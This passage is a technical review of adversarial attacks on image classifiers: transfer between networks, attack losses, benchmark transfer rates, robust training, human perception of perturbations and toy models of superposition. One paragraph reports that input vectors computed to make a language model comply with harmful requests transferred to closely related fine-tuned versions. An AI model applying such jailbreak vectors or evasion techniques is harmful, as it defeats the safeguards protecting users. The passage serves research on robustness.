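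They also compared the networks' gradients, found cosines close to zero, and concluded that the gradients are almost perpendicular. Attacks can still transfer between such networks. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.05, though close to zero, is nearly twenty times what chance gives. With a perturbation as large as theirs, even a small overlap can make another network misclassify the image.

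An attacker can make the overlap larger by attacking several networks at once. Liu and colleagues perturbed images to raise the target's average probability over four of their networks, then tested the images on the fifth. Nakkiran's attack did roughly the reverse, keeping ten other networks on the original class so that the perturbation could use only what was peculiar to one network. With perturbations about a third larger than before, Liu's fifth network classified 38 to 46 per cent of images as the target when it was a ResNet, 24 per cent when it was VGG-16 and 11 per cent when it was GoogLeNet. The ResNets may have been the most vulnerable because the four attacked networks then included two other ResNets. In a slice drawn for one such attack, the target's region had almost the same centre in the fifth network as in the other four, but was much smaller.

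### Aiming at a photograph's activations

The feature-matching attack in the table ignores the logits. It takes a photograph **x**_t of the target class and minimises

J = ‖f_L(**x**_t) − f_L(**x** + **δ**)‖₂,

where f_L gives the attacked model's activations at a chosen layer L. The attack still moves only the pixels, by the sign of the gradient, but it aims to make layer L respond to the dog as it responds to one particular picture of an aeroplane.

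An attack on the logit can use any combination of activations that the last layers count towards the target, including combinations that no photograph produces. Feature matching discourages these because it pulls the activations towards those of a real image of the target class. If the receiving model has learned similar intermediate features, the same pixels should activate them too. Inkawhich and colleagues could not verify this inside the receiving model, but their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with it. With DenseNet-121 as the attacked model, feature matching caused chosen errors at about twice the rate of PGD.

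The choice of layer greatly affected how often the attacked images fooled other models. The best layer was deep in DenseNet-121 and in the middle of VGG-19, whichever network received the images. Layers tended to work well when images of different classes produced clearly different activations there, although the layer with the clearest separation was not always the best.

In the ImageNet version of DenseNet-121, no layer separated the classes well. Feature matching caused three times as many errors there as PGD, but only about 3 per cent of those errors produced the target class, about the same share as for PGD. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two networks arrange their classes, but by their own figures, much of the failure occurred on the attacked model. Of the images that reached the target on that model, 8.63 per cent also reached it on the receiving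 model, compared with 2.57 per cent of all images. The attack can therefore have succeeded on the attacked model for at most 30 per cent of images.

### More steps and a simpler loss

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports on a contest held in 2017, when ten steps were normal for an attack. In it, one of the leading teams describes ten-step targeted attacks on single networks. These attacks lowered the accuracy of other networks, but the report gives the rate at which those networks predicted the attacker's chosen class as close to zero.

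Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that this habit had hidden how well targeted attacks can transfer. Simple attacks, which need no extra data or specially trained model, transferred surprisingly well once they had enough steps to converge. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports results for the loss they recommended, using sign attacks on ImageNet networks, for which the customary L-infinity budget is 16/255. When images attacked on one convolutional network were tested on another, the second network predicted the attacker's chosen class for 31.4 per cent of them after 20 steps, 64.0 after 100 and 71.8 after 300. Long attacks did not transfer well between every pair of networks, however. Across all twelve ordered pairs of four networks, the rates after 300 steps ranged from 1.3 to 71.8 per cent.

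The loss is just the target's logit with its sign reversed:

L = −z_t.

Its gradient with respect to the target's logit, z_t, is always −1, so the attack doesn't stall once the target class leads, as a targeted cross-entropy attack does. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is −0.5 when they are tied, but only about −0.007 when the target leads by 5 and about −0.00005 when it leads by 10. Stalling does no harm on the attacked model, but a lead that is large enough there may be too small on another model. In the three-class example, about 52 per cent of the perturbation's effect must carry over to fool the other model if the perturbation raises the target's logit by 5 on the attacked model, but only about 29 per cent if it raises the logit by 10.

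Measurements in *Logit Margin Matters* support this account, showing that the target's margin kept growing under the logit loss but not under cross-entropy. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), rescales the logits during the attack to widen the margin and reports higher success than with the plain logit loss.

The shrinking gradient may not be the whole explanation, since a sign attack discards the gradient's size. Size can still matter if the attack uses momentum, which adds up successive gradients. Unless the attack rescales each gradient, the tiny late ones hardly change the sum. The gradients of the logit loss and cross-entropy also differ in direction. The logit loss uses only the target's logit, while each cross-entropy step also lowers the logits of the target's strongest competitors on the attacked model, which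 may not be its strongest competitors on another network.

### Rates in the 2026 benchmark

Researchers have developed many more attacks since then, but often tested them under different conditions. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) therefore reran many of them on the same 1,000 photographs. They computed most of the attacks on a ResNet-50, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The benchmark has no L2 results, and its budget allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to about 24, eight times the usual L2 budget. Untargeted attacks ran for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300.

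The table lists a selection of transfer rates. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the other networks are convolutional. The untargeted rates include any misclassification, while the targeted rates include only images classified as the attacker's chosen class.

| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 (attacked) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | any error | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
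| Ten sign steps | any error | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten sign steps with momentum | any error | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Learned image changes (L2T) | any error | 99.5% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% |
| Random image changes (OPS) | any error | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Logit loss | chosen error | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Mixed-in clean activations (CFM) | chosen error | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
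| Many image regions at once | chosen error | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% |
| Learned image changes (L2T) | chosen error | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

Taking ten plain sign steps instead of one doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowered it on every other network in the table. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50's gradient that other networks don't share. Momentum reverses this drop by averaging successive gradients, which tends to cancel details that change from step to step.

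The more successful attacks take the same idea further by randomly altering the image or the network while computing the gradient. The perturbation then has to work despite these alterations, and switching to another network amounts to a larger one. CFM, for example, mixes the attacked image's activations with those of unrelated clean images. The attack in the second-to-last row, from *Everywhere Attack* (2025), works on many small regions of the image to cover whichever ones another network relies on.

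On some networks, L2T now causes a chosen error almost as often as it causes any error. On Swin, the untargeted attack caused an error in 86.4 per cent of images, and the targeted attack caused the chosen error in 84.3 per cent, though with thirty times as many steps. On ViT, the rates were 63.2 and 41.5 per cent. The near-zero rates of 2016 were therefore partly due to the attacks used then, not only to a lack of common structure between networks. Averaging over several attacked networks, as Liu and colleagues did, does not replace these newer methods. In the benchmark, it produced the chosen error for at least 98.9 per cent of images on three convolutional networks, but for 0.9 per cent on Swin and none on ViT.

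The logit loss did much worse here than in earlier tests. It reached the target for only 57.2 per cent of images on ResNet-50 itself, so poor transfer does not explain many of its failures on other networks. Wang and colleagues note that the newer published ResNet weights are more robust than the old ones, which may account for part of the difference.

Their results only partly support their conclusion that manipulating intermediate activations consistently works better for targeted attacks than manipulating the logits. CFM is well ahead of the logit loss, but a method that fine-tunes attacked images at a middle layer produced the chosen error for only 11.5 per cent of images on VGG-16, half the rate of the logit loss, even though it succeeded for 97.3 per cent on ResNet-50.

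Targeted attacks transferred to an adversarially trained classifier at rates of 0.3 per cent or lower, except for the targeted form of OPS, which scored 45.2 per cent. That figure may mistakenly include all errors, not only those where the classifier chose the target class. The same classifier misclassified about 40 per cent of images under even the weakest untargeted attacks, probably because it also gets many clean images wrong.

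### Which networks make good sources

All these figures depend on the attacked model as well as the attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) assembled 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. To test transfer, they attacked eight of these models, four of each kind, and ran the resulting images through sixteen larger ones, eight of each kind. The attack was untargeted, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. It uses gradient-sign steps with momentum, and averages the gradient over progressively brighter copies of the image, starting from black. The table gives the receiving models' accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

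| Attacked model | Ordinary receiving models | Robustly trained receiving models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robustly trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks computed on robustly trained models did more damage, by about 6 percentage points against ordinary models and 35 against robustly trained ones. This held for convolutional networks, for transformers, and for transfer between the two. Experiments from 2021 had already suggested the same for targeted attacks, since perturbations computed on slightly robust convolutional networks also made transformers predict the target class.

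Awad and colleagues infer from the 13.16 per cent figure that robust models are especially vulnerable to one another. Comparisons along the bottom row are unreliable, however, because robust training lowers accuracy on clean images. The robust versions of several large receiving models were only 59 to 69 per cent accurate before any attack, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The attack budget was also eight times the 2/255 used in their training, which does not prepare a network for perturbations that large.

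They attribute the result to differences in what the two kinds of network respond to. In maps of which pixels most affect the output, a robustly trained DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape should affect any network that recognises birds by their shape. This explanation is plausible, but the maps cover only a few examples and don't show whether changes to those pixels make the attack transfer.

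The difference in budgets can explain why this finding seems to conflict with the control in Ilyas and colleagues' retraining experiment, where a new network learned very little from perturbations made with a robustly trained classifier. The control used an L2 budget of 0.5, within which an attack can do little against a robust classifier. Awad's group went far beyond the training budget, where an attack can substantially change the features that robust networks rely on.

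Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, looked at what else two networks need to have in common. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated. The detectors covered every combination of six backbones (the underlying network designs), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images. The researchers then attacked 2,000 manipulated images on every detector, under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, to make them pass as authentic, which is the only error a detector can make on a manipulated image.

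Both attacks succeeded on the attacked detector more than 99 per cent of the time on average. On the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded for an average of 7.21 per cent of images, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack for 19.52 per cent. The Carlini and Wagner version averages the gradient over slight rotations, shifts and noise, and requires the wrong class to lead by a clear margin. The next table shows by how many percentage points the success rate rose when the attacked detector and the other detector shared a property, with the other properties matched.

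| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner version |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Shared pretraining raised transfer under both attacks, so training a network for a new task evidently doesn't erase the sensitivities it acquired earlier. How the other properties rank in their effect on transfer depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack exploits the local shape of the decision boundary, which depends on the detector's design, and that the other attack exploits cues learned from the data. They did not measure gradients or activations to test this, and they trained each detector only once.

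These low averages also show that having only two classes doesn't make transfer easy. The detectors had learned rather different cues. Those trained on one kind of manipulation were good at telling it from authentic images, with a mean score of 93.1 per cent, where guessing gives 50. But across all 60 detectors, the mean score for a mixture of manipulations was 75.3 per cent.

Even when the average success rate is low, many images can have at least one perturbation that fools the receiving detector. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as a success if any one of many perturbations fooled that detector. The mean success rate by this measure was 64.48 per cent, even after excluding source detectors that had the same backbone as the receiving detector or had trained on all its manipulated images. This is an upper bound, because the best perturbation for each image is chosen after the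 results are known.

### The same function with different activations

Two networks can also agree on every image while their activations have little in common. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use this case to separate perturbations of pixels from perturbations of activations. Their first network turns an image **x** into a vector φ(**x**) of H activations and computes a score from it,

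f(**x**) = **w** · φ(**x**).

The second network uses the activations **Q**⁻¹φ(**x**) and the weights **Q**ᵀ**w**, where **Q** is an invertible matrix, for example a rotation. Its score is

(**Q**ᵀ**w**) · (**Q**⁻¹φ(**x**)) = **w** · **QQ**⁻¹φ(**x**) = **w** · φ(**x**).

The scores are equal for every image, attacked images included, so every pixel perturbation transfers perfectly.

Now suppose that the experimenter adds a vector **d** directly to the activations. The first network's score rises by **w** · **d**, the second's by **w** · **Qd**. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best choice for the first network is **d** = ε**w**/‖**w**‖₂, which raises its score by ε‖**w**‖₂. The share of this gain that the second network also shows is

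R = (**w** · **Qw**) / ‖**w**‖₂² = cos θ,

where **Q** is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and θ is the angle between **w** and **Qw**. In the smallest case, each network has two activations, and the second network stores them in the opposite order. If the first network's score is its first activation, the second network's score is its second activation. Adding 1 to the first activation then raises one score by 1 and leaves the other unchanged.

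For a random **Q**, R is as likely to be negative as positive, so the perturbation lowers the second network's score as often as it raises it. The average size of R is about √(2/(πH)), which is 0.035 for H = 512 activations. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance that R exceeds 0.2 in size at this H is below 1 in 13,000. As H grows, the average size falls more slowly than the chance of such a large value. Halving the average to 0.018 takes four times as many activations.

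Unlike a vector added directly to the activations, a pixel perturbation passes through each network's own weights. If the first network's activations move by **Δ**, the second's move by **Q**⁻¹**Δ**, which is the right direction for its weights. The pixel attack can therefore transfer even between networks whose "bed" directions look unrelated.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95 per cent accuracy, that differed only in their random seed. For each attack, they took 20 images of one class and computed a single (universal) perturbation for all of them, aimed at one target class. They applied it to the pixels or to the activations of layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They counted a success only when a network predicted the target class.

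The pixel perturbations succeeded on the other networks about as often as on the attacked ones, or slightly less often. The activation perturbations worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others. Those at layer 1 sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' activations have not diverged much by that layer. Computing a perturbation on up to seven networks at once made no clear difference, although it did in the 2016 experiment, where the networks had different designs.

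The pixel result may depend on the size of the perturbations, which had L-infinity budgets from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the smallest budget is about eight times the customary 8/255, and the largest would let the attack replace the whole image. Perturbations of that size can contain visible parts of the target class, which any accurate classifier might recognise. The test supports the contrast between pixels and activations, but it provides little evidence of how often a small L2 perturbation would make a network trained from another seed predict the same target class.

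The proof has a similar limit, because it assumes two networks that never disagree, so any pixel perturbation that fools one also fools the other. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Partial transfer has to come from differences between the functions that the networks compute. Two classifiers can agree on nearly every photograph and still respond differently to the faint patterns that an attack adds.

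They also used language models to test the opposite case, in which activations do line up. They fine-tuned one model on three datasets and saved 13 closely related versions, whose activations for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. Artificial input vectors computed to make one version comply with harmful requests often worked just as well on the others. Between independently trained models, the average similarity was below 0.05, and vectors computed for one model almost always failed on another.

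## Attacks on robustly trained classifiers, and what people see

The networks in most transfer tests have much in common, often including their training photographs. People share neither a classifier's design nor its training, so they resemble the attacked model less than other networks do. They usually still see the original object after an attack on an ordinarily trained classifier. But if the classifier was trained on attacked images, a large enough perturbation often looks like part of the target class, and people may report that class too.

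### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss L on clean images low. Adversarial training under an L2 budget looks instead for

min_θ E[ max_{‖**δ**‖₂ ≤ ε} L(θ, **x** + **δ**, y) ],

where y is the correct class and E the average over training images. The inner maximum is an untargeted PGD attack on the network as it currently stands. The outer minimum is the training itself, which changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels. The two steps alternate, because each change to the weights calls for new perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used seven PGD steps of length 0.1 and a budget of 0.5. Each weight update then takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

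A small example shows why this changes the features that a classifier can use. Suppose an image has two values. The coarse one is +1 or −1 and has the sign of the correct class in 95 per cent of images. The faint one is +0.1 or −0.1 and always has the right sign. A classifier that adds the coarse value to 20 times the faint one gets every clean image right. But its score for the correct class is never above 3, and an attack with an L2 budget of 0.3 can lower that score by about 6, so the attack succeeds on every image. A classifier that uses only the coarse value is 95 per cent accurate both with and without the attack. No weighting can improve on both figures. To get the last 5 per cent of clean images right, a classifier must weight the faint value more than ten times as heavily as the coarse one, and the attack can then reverse every answer.

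Attacks on the two classifiers also produce different perturbations. On a typical image, fooling the first takes a perturbation of length 0.15, nearly all of it in the faint value, while fooling the second takes one of length 1, all of it in the coarse value. If people can see the coarse value but not the faint one, they will notice a change only in the attack on the second classifier.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved a similar result for L-infinity attacks. In their data, one value matches the label 95 per cent of the time, and each of d others averages about 3/√d standard deviations towards the correct class. Classifying by the average of the d values is more than 99 per cent accurate, but an attack that shifts each of them twice as far towards the wrong class reverses the average. Any classifier that is 99 per cent accurate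 on clean data is at most 19 per cent accurate under attack. The proof doesn't carry over to L2, because shifting all d values that far takes an L2 length of 6, whatever d is, while reversing the single strong value takes only 2. Under L2, the vulnerable features are those that vary very little within a class, as in Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model.

### Perturbations that look like something

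In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues ran untargeted PGD attacks, which maximised the loss, with budgets far above those used in training. When they attacked ordinary classifiers, the resulting images looked like noisy versions of the originals. With the same budget, the images made by attacking robustly trained classifiers showed recognisable characteristics of another class and could often pass for members of it.

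A year later, Santurkar and colleagues got the same effect with targeted PGD, which let the experimenter choose what appeared. The table gives the L2 budgets.

| Experiment | Goal | Training budget | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | any error | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | any error | 1 | 40 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | chosen class | 3.5 | 300 |
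| Santurkar and colleagues, horses to zebras and back | chosen class | 5 | 60 |

For comparison, two ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, and no two images of that size can be more than 388 apart, so a budget of 300 is hardly a limit. The pictures made with it show the direction of the classifier's gradient, but not that a small change in that direction would be enough. The listed training settings for Restricted ImageNet are also odd, since seven steps of 0.1 can move an image by only 0.7. Either the training attack used much less than its budget of 3.5 or the step size is a misprint.

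Some of what these perturbations add still affects networks more than people. Santurkar and colleagues also generated whole images by running the attack from blurry random starting points. Their images had an Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate classifier labels confidently and variedly, of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. They did worse on a second measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). The researchers attribute the high Inception Score to the generated images being in effect attacked images, which transfer to the scoring network and make it overconfident.

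Robust training also does not guarantee that the visible feature a classifier learns is the right one. A classifier trained against L-infinity attacks to tell horses from zebras seems to have learned to associate horses with blue sky, and attacking it did not turn zebras into plausible horses.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing leads to recognisable perturbations, as adversarial training does. Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by averaging its decisions over many noisy copies of the image. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct what a network has learned about its training data, found that in newer models too, more robust networks generally gave gradients with more recognisable structure.

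### What ordinary attacks do to people

Researchers' own impression that an image they made looks like a zebra is weak evidence, so others have asked people who did not know what the attacks were for. Early results disagreed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that machines gave to a wide range of attacked and synthetic images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. Because participants had few answers to choose from, they could make educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. Many of the images were also very different from a photograph with a faint perturbation.

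Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, designed a test that removes both problems. They made two attacked versions of one photograph, of an omelette for example, with one targeted at "cat" and the other at "truck". They showed participants both versions side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat. In other blocks of trials, they asked which looked more like a truck. The omelette is in both pictures, so it can't favour either answer, and a participant who just picks the more distorted picture will be right on one question and wrong on the other.

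The targeted attacks used L-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels. Across 389 participants, answers followed the attack an average of 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance (95 per cent confidence interval). The effect grew with the budget but was reliable even at 2 levels, which on these images allows an L2 length of at most about 3.5. At that budget, people's answers followed the attack in 52 per cent of trials, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network not used to make the images. Relative to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, the effect on people was about a seventeenth of the effect on the network.

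One companion experiment compared a photograph attacked to look more like its own class with a version attacked to look less like it. The other compared an attacked image with the same photograph after the perturbation was flipped left to right, which keeps the perturbation's size and texture but means it no longer lines up with the picture. Both effects were small but in the predicted direction. When people had to classify a single attacked image, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

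Each perturbation had to work on six ordinary networks at once and under random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Both requirements tend to improve transfer between networks, so the 52 per cent is probably higher than plain PGD on a single network would give.

Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, and that how similar their architectures are matters little. Vision transformers are less like the visual system than convolutional networks are, yet their perturbations influenced people at least as much. In direct comparisons, participants preferred the transformers' images as examples of the target class. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and the difference in edges weakly predicted which image people chose.

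### What attacks on robust classifiers do to people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, carried out the experiment closest to a targeted L2 attack on people. They used L2 PGD to attack four ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, taken from the nine animal groups of Restricted ImageNet, they made one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, at a range of budgets up to 50.

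Each trial showed one image for 200 milliseconds, then nine buttons labelled with the animal groups in random positions. The 119 participants, recruited online, chose the label that best described the image. Some trials showed only a circle or a triangle, and the researchers used errors on these to estimate how often each person answered at random and correct for it.

When the perturbations came from the network trained at a budget of 3 and the attack budget was 30, about 90 per cent of people's answers to the untargeted images no longer named the original class. For the targeted images, people chose the target class about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected from random guessing. Perturbations from the ordinary network had no targeted effect on people.

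That last result is consistent with the small effect that Veerabadran and colleagues found. In a nine-way choice, people nearly always pick the photographed animal over the class the perturbation targets, whereas comparing paired images cancels out the photographed animal's influence.

A budget of 30 is ten times the usual one for ImageNet and comes to about 20 brightness levels per pixel value, so the changes are visible. It is still less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because when the researchers moved each photograph the same distance towards a real photograph of the target class as a control, people chose the target no more often than before. The effect also depended little on the starting image. The success rate was 55 per cent with arbitrary pictures from the internet and 70 per cent with noise. With the best network,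 the target's share of the answers passed 10 per cent at a budget of only 9.

To compare people fairly with networks, Gaziv and colleagues gave the untargeted images to a second network with the same design and robust training but a different random seed. People needed perturbations about twice as large in L2 norm to reach the same error rate as this network. The human visual system therefore responds to attacks on robustly trained networks somewhat like a less sensitive network of the same kind, at least when people must choose among nine animals.

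*L-WISE* (2024) used the same kind of perturbation to raise the score of the true class rather than a wrong one, which helped people name it. Novices who learned to classify images with this help, and with examples chosen for their difficulty, did better on later tests and spent 20 to 23 per cent less time in training. The tasks included classifying skin lesions and tissue samples. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) examines differences between people, which the 2023 experiment left open. It generates images near the boundaries between a network's classes, where people tend to disagree, and tunes networks to the answers of a group or one person to steer what that person reports.

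### More human features, or fewer cheap directions

Robust training might give a network features more like those of human vision. Or it might only remove the directions in which a short perturbation changes the logits a lot. In that case, an ordinary network would also respond to ears and stripes, but PGD would produce fainter patterns instead because they raise the target's logit more for the same length. Both accounts predict recognisable perturbations for robustly trained networks, so finding them doesn't show which account is right.

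Randomized smoothing slightly supports the explanation based on directions in which small changes strongly affect the classifier, because it produces the effect using only random noise, which carries no information about human vision. So does a result from *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), in which Srinivas and colleagues measured how closely gradients match the directions that make an image more typical of natural images. The match improved with robustness up to an intermediate level and then got worse. They argue that the match depends on insensitivity to changes that lead away from natural images. Too much robustness also reduces sensitivity to changes that a classifier needs to detect. The human experiment also hints at an intermediate optimum, since a training budget of 1 was too weak and one of 10 was slightly less efficient than 3.

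Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the link in reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained classifiers directly to have recognisable gradients, and these classifiers became more robust. We would expect this if human-like features brought robustness with them. But forcing the gradient into recognisable directions also leaves less of it in the unrecognisable directions where a small change to the image can alter the classifier's output, so the result fits either explanation.

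Recordings from monkeys distinguish the accounts better. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robustly trained one as models of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. The two predicted the neurons' responses to natural images almost equally well. But when the researchers used each network to design images that should raise a neuron's firing by set amounts, the robust network's images did so precisely, and the ordinary network's did so far less precisely.

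*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* compares a wider range of models and finds that those that fail to control neurons tend to make very fine-grained changes to images, which affect the neurons less. Some of these models can still predict which images designed with other models will work. They must therefore already represent much of what the neurons respond to, but their gradients don't lead there. This matches the account in which an attack follows the directions that change the model's output most for a given L2 distance.

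The strongest evidence for that account comes from neurons, not from people's judgements. It also suggests that "only" is too dismissive, because once the directions in which tiny changes alter a classifier's answer are gone, the remaining ones fit biological vision well enough to be useful. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) used a network to design barely visible perturbations that raised the activity of chosen sites in three macaques, with much smaller effects on the other recorded sites. The network overestimated the size of the effects, much as robust networks overestimate how easily people change their answers. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) attacked models fitted to human brain scans and found brain-like directions in the robustly trained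 models but not in the ordinary ones.

### Where robust classifiers and people still part

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for image changes that leave a network's answer the same, the opposite of what an attack looks for. Starting from noise, they adjusted an image until the activations it produced at one layer of the network matched those for a photograph, then asked people to name the object from 16 categories. With ordinary networks, people could recognise images matched at early layers but did little better than chance with those matched at the last layers, although the network classified them correctly. Adversarial training and other changes to training and architecture made the images easier to recognise, but in every network those matched at late layers remained much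 harder to recognise than photographs.

If robust training had given the networks the features people use, people should have recognised these images. Feather and colleagues also found that people recognised a network's images more easily when other networks recognised them too. Much of the mismatch between networks and people is therefore specific to each network, like the bugs in Nakkiran's attack.

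In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers trained against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255. For each pair, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a share of the 1,008 images. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 to 51.3 per cent for the four classifiers.

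The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so exactly one agrees with a person each time, and their average agreement has to be 50 per cent however good either one is. But none of the four individual classifiers stood out, whereas in simulations, one that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about 86 per cent.

Another 17 robust classifiers were not used to make the images, so the way the images were made did not prevent them from agreeing with people. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. But the images were selected for disagreement between robust classifiers, not between people, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. Among these 17, the more robust classifiers agreed with people no better than the others.

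Earlier work cited by Reznik and colleagues found that when an image is made so that a robust classifier and an ordinary one disagree about it, people tend to agree with the robust one. Robust training thus brings a classifier's judgments closer to people's than ordinary training does, but not very close. Adversarial training constrains the classifier only within a short distance of the training photographs, and these generated images are farther away.

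In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from many random noise images for each class and adjusted them along the gradient until the network was more than 90 per cent confident of that class. They then estimated how many directions the resulting images vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while photographs of a single class vary substantially in only about 10.

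Part of this contrast comes from the method. An ordinary network needs only a slight change to become confident, so the images stay close to the noise they started from, which varies in every direction. The count therefore partly reflects how small a change the attack needs. Across 18 networks, the count fell as accuracy under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255 rose, as one would expect if robust training removes directions in which a small change is enough. Even in the most robust networks, it stayed far above the figure for photographs. The images began to look to people like the class the network assigned only in the few classes where the count came closest to that figure.

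## Small models that explain the attack by overlapping features

Robust training seems to remove directions in which a tiny change to an image alters the logits a lot. It is less clear why ordinary classifiers have so many of these directions. One explanation is that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap and a change to one feature also affects others. Nobody knows the full list of features in a real classifier, so researchers have mostly studied this idea in small artificial models, where they choose the features and can calculate the best attack exactly.

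### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values **x** into fewer activations **h** and then recover the list:

**h** = **Wx**,  **x**′ = ReLU(**W**ᵀ**h** + **b**).

Each column of **W** is the direction that represents one feature, and **b** holds a learned constant for each feature. In the opening example, the network had five features of varying importance but only two activations. When the features were rarely zero, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

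Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and its cost is interference. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, then reading the activations along the five directions gives

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

Only the first reading is real. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant in **b** can remove the two readings of 0.31. This works as long as few features are active at once, because the false readings are then unlikely to add up.

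An attacker can make them add up. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the first reading and can change the five feature values by a total L2 length of 1. If each feature had its own dimension, the attacker would do best to raise the first value by 1, which would raise the reading by 1. In the pentagon, the best perturbation changes all five values in proportion to the five readings above and raises the first reading by about 1.58. Changes to the other four features supply 60 per cent of that rise. The rise is the square root of 2.5, the number of features per dimension, and the same rule holds whenever the directions are spread evenly.

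Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks to make them recover the list of input features less accurately, under an L2 budget of a tenth of the average input length. They calculated the attack from the weights because gradient descent had trouble with very sparse features, for which the ReLUs output zero 99 per cent of the time and so mask the gradient. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to attacks on real networks.

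### The best perturbation in a linear bottleneck

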